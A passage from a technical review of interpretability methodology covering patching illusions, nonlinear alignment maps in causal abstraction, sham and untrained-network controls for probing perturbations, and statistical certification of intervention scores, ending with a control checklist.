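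| What the experimenter patches | Patched (h₁, h₂) | Output y |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0) | 1 |
| h₁ only | (−1, 0) | 1 |
| h₂ only | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Both units | (−1, 0) | 1 |
| The part along v | (0, −1) | −1 |
| The remainder | (0, 1) | 3 |

The patch along v gives exactly the donor's output, but it does so by copying x from a unit that has no effect on the output into one that normally never varies. This makes v look like the direction in which the network stores x. Splitting the full patch into the part along v and the remainder, as in the experiment proposed earlier for probe directions, reveals the problem, because each part changes the output on its own but the full patch does not.

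Searching for a direction by optimisation makes this more likely. For a direction at angle θ to the h₁ axis, the patch changes h₂ by −2·cos θ·sin θ, which is zero along either axis and largest in magnitude at 45°. A search for the direction that best reproduces the donor's output will therefore find an equal mixture of the useless unit and the dormant one.

Makelov and colleagues propose two tests. The first removes the causally disconnected part of v and patches along the remaining part, h₂ in this example. If the effect disappears, the original result was probably an illusion. If the effect stays about the same, that is evidence against an illusion. The second test compares how much ordinary states vary along the two parts. In the example, h₁ varies between −1 and 1, while h₂ does not vary.

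In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet this technical definition of an illusion, so the tests could reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues would accept. Wu and colleagues attribute the illusions reported in real models to choices in training and evaluation. Geiger is also an author of the Makelov paper.

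The reply disputes the definition and how well it applies in practice, but the arithmetic of the example is still correct. Directions in a real network are seldom completely dormant, so the verdict depends on how much a direction can vary and still count as dormant. It seems better to report how much of the effect survives the first test than to label each direction as real or illusory.

### Alignment maps that fit any algorithm

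Researchers can also search for a whole algorithm instead of one direction. In causal abstraction, they propose an algorithm with inner variables and test whether the network implements it. They run the algorithm on one input but set a variable to the value it takes on another input. They then make the corresponding swap in the network and check whether the two outputs agree. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps for which they do.

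To decide which swap corresponds, the researcher trains an invertible alignment map φ, which rewrites the hidden state in new coordinates and reserves some of them for each variable. The network then continues from

h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h) with the reserved coordinates from the donor)

Distributed alignment search, the usual method, restricts φ to rotations and reflections. Causal abstraction itself does not require this restriction.

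Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without it, some φ makes any algorithm for the task match any network perfectly, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
2. Different inputs lead to different states in every layer.
3. For every possible output, every layer has at least one state that produces it.
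4. The neurons can be divided up so that the network computes its parts in the same order as the algorithm computes its variables.
5. The network solves the task.

The matching φ works much like a lookup table. Each state identifies its input, so φ can map the state to the value the algorithm's variable would have for that input. After the swap, φ⁻¹ can return a state that produces the same output as the algorithm, because such a state always exists. The algorithm's structure is then in φ and may be absent from the network.

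The theorem guarantees that such a map exists, but not that a researcher could find it from limited data. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained nonlinear maps on real networks, including some that violate the fifth assumption. In the IOI task, a model has to name the person who receives something. The proposed algorithm has a variable for which of the two names is repeated as the giver. Pythia models with 31 and 70 million parameters never learn this task, but they could still be aligned with the algorithm. The alignment was perfect for randomly initialised models of every size tested.

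The 410-million-parameter Pythia begins to learn the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer nonlinear map achieved nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including before training, so its score contained almost no information about what the model had learned. The IIA of linear maps rose roughly as the model's own accuracy did. In a small network that compares pairs of vectors, certain variables had seemed easier to find in early layers than in the third when the maps were linear, but that difference disappeared with nonlinear maps.

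One remedy is to restrict φ to linear maps, if there is independent reason to think that the network represents the variables linearly. This is only a partial remedy, because linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task. Another remedy is to report how IIA changes with the complexity of φ. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose a point on that curve, and they note that research on probes never settled the same question.

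A third remedy is to test generalisation more strictly. The nonlinear maps worked on new sentences but failed when those sentences used names that had not occurred in training. An ordinary train-test split would not have revealed this failure.

### Untrained networks and sham runs

An untrained network is a useful control for response readout as well. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* tests whether the location of a perturbation can be read from the network's later states. The experimenters add a vector to the hidden states of one sentence in a numbered list of nine. They then use a linear probe on the state at a later token to predict which sentence was perturbed. Chance accuracy is 11.1%.

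In one experiment, the list was followed by a question about which sentence had changed, and the vector was four times as long as a typical state. Before OLMo 3 32B had any training, the probe was right 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. After the model had trained on 8.4 billion tokens, the probe's accuracy rose to 98.3%, while the model's own answers were still at chance. Training the model evidently made the location much easier to read, but did not create the signal.

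*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* also reports a version without the question. The table gives the probe's percentage accuracy immediately after the list and 256 tokens later. The strength is the vector's length relative to that of a typical state.

| Strength | Random weights, after list | Random weights, 256 tokens later | Trained weights, after list | Trained weights, 256 tokens later |
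|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.5 | 10.9 | 14.3 | 14.1 |
| 4 | 27.4 | 19.1 | 53.0 | 14.8 |
| 8 | 31.5 | 21.5 | 48.1 | 14.3 |

A network with random weights can carry the location to later tokens, because attention mixes information from earlier positions even without training. A readable response alone is therefore not evidence of learned content.

In the row for strength 0, the probe scored about 14% with trained weights although there was no perturbation to find, and further checks did not reveal the cause. The 14.8% in the last column is therefore no evidence of a trace of the perturbation when compared with 14.1%, though it might look like a faint one when compared with 11.1%.

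The traces also depended on the format of the text. Probes trained on the random networks identified the sentence in 20.6–28.9% of cases on new numbered lists, but in only 11.1–12.2% when the experimenters removed the numbering. Removing the numbering also shortens the text and shifts every position, so the numbering itself may not be the cause. A newly trained probe might still find the information, so the failure does not show that it was gone.

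In a sham run, the experimenter follows the whole procedure but sets the intervention's strength to 0, so nothing changes. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, used sham runs to test whether language models can tell that someone has altered their computation. A model that always answers "yes" detects every intervention, but it also reports one in every sham run, so its AUROC is 0.5. Over 11,216 pairs of real and sham runs, the AUROC was 0.5007. An equivalence test, which checks whether an effect lies within a narrow range around zero, put any advantage below 0.15 percentage points.

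This null result is informative because Ferrara also showed that the method could detect a positive result. A version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to report such interventions correctly classified all 100 real and all 100 sham runs, with directions absent from its training. Linear probes on the activations of two ordinary models detected the interventions with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy.

Ferrara also criticises the usual control of adding a random vector of the same length. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the directions the network uses, so it disrupts the network less than a chosen direction does. The chosen direction may seem special merely because of this difference. Activation plateaus make the problem worse, since one vector may cross the boundary of a plateau while another of the same length stays inside. Ferrara therefore rescales the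 random vector until it changes the output as much as the chosen one does. This calibration worked for one model but overshot for another, and Ferrara tested the remaining models only with random vectors of length 1.

### Scoring the intervention itself

A researcher can also measure how well an edit did what it was meant to do. Canby and colleagues, who studied subject–verb agreement in BERT, use two scores for this. Completeness (C) measures how fully the edit changed the representation of the target property, and selectivity (S) measures how little it changed other properties. This is a different quantity from Hewitt and Liang's selectivity, which compares a probe's accuracy on real and random labels. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores:

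reliability = 2CS / (C + S)

Reliability is the harmonic mean of an edit's completeness and selectivity, which is suitable because neither quality can make up for a lack of the other. An edit with a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.3 has a reliability of 0.45, well below the arithmetic mean of 0.6. In the experiments, methods that scored higher on one tended to score lower on the other. The scores rely on probes, so they can miss whatever the probes miss, and selectivity covers only the other properties the researcher thought to check.

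Sampling error is a separate problem. Researchers often try a few thousand interventions, look at the results along the way and stop when the score looks convincing. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, provides confidence intervals that allow for this. The score has to lie between 0 and 1, and the researcher must state which inputs and which interventions it averages over. If the number of runs n is fixed in advance, the average score lies within

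√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the true average with probability at least 1 − δ. To allow the researcher to check after every run, Asiaee replaces δ with 6δ/(π²n²). These smaller error probabilities add up to δ over all n, so the guarantee holds at every check simultaneously. With δ = 0.05 and 5,000 runs, the margin grows from 0.019 to 0.046. A more elaborate method, which exploits the fact that scores often vary little, needed 10 to 30 times fewer runs in the experiments.

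A claim that two networks respond alike to interventions has to specify the interventions, because the result can depend on them. Asiaee compressed a layer of a digit classifier from 512 neurons to 256, then compared the compressed network with the original while swapping neuron values between images. When each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, the best compressed version agreed with the original in 99.0% of cases, and 64 runs were enough to certify agreement of at least 90%. When the chance was 50%, agreement fell to 68.9%.

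Intervals can also show that a ranking has little support. For the IOI task in GPT-2, circuits of 3 and 13 heads recovered 96.4% and 97.2% of the original behaviour. After 2,000 runs, the simpler intervals extended about 7 points either side of each estimate. The tighter intervals extended only about half a point either side, but those for the two circuits still overlapped slightly.

Asiaee acknowledges that the guarantees apply to the estimate, not to its interpretation. In the dormant-pathway example, patching along v produces the donor's output for every pair of inputs, so the illusion would get an excellent score with a very narrow interval.

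### A control protocol

The following checks apply to most experiments that read information from a network's response. Before starting, the researcher should choose the site, the quantity to record, and the range of inputs and perturbations the conclusion will cover.

1. Run shams. Repeat the whole procedure with d = 0, including the assignment of labels and the training of the reader. Use the resulting accuracy as the baseline, even if it differs from theoretical chance.
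2. Add random directions of the same length at the same site, and use many of them, since a single one may be unusual. Then rescale them to disturb the output as much as the chosen direction does, and compare again.
3. Sweep the size of the perturbation in both signs. A linear response changes sign with d, so R(d) + R(−d) should be close to zero for small perturbations. If an effect appears only at large sizes, check whether random directions produce it too.
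4. Repeat the experiment with untrained weights. Use several random initialisations, scale the perturbation to each network's own activations, and train a new reader for each. Only the part of the result that exceeds this baseline can count as evidence of learning.
5. Train a direct probe of equal capacity on the unperturbed states, with the same labels and the same division into training and test examples. Test both readers on text in a new format as well as on new examples in the old one.
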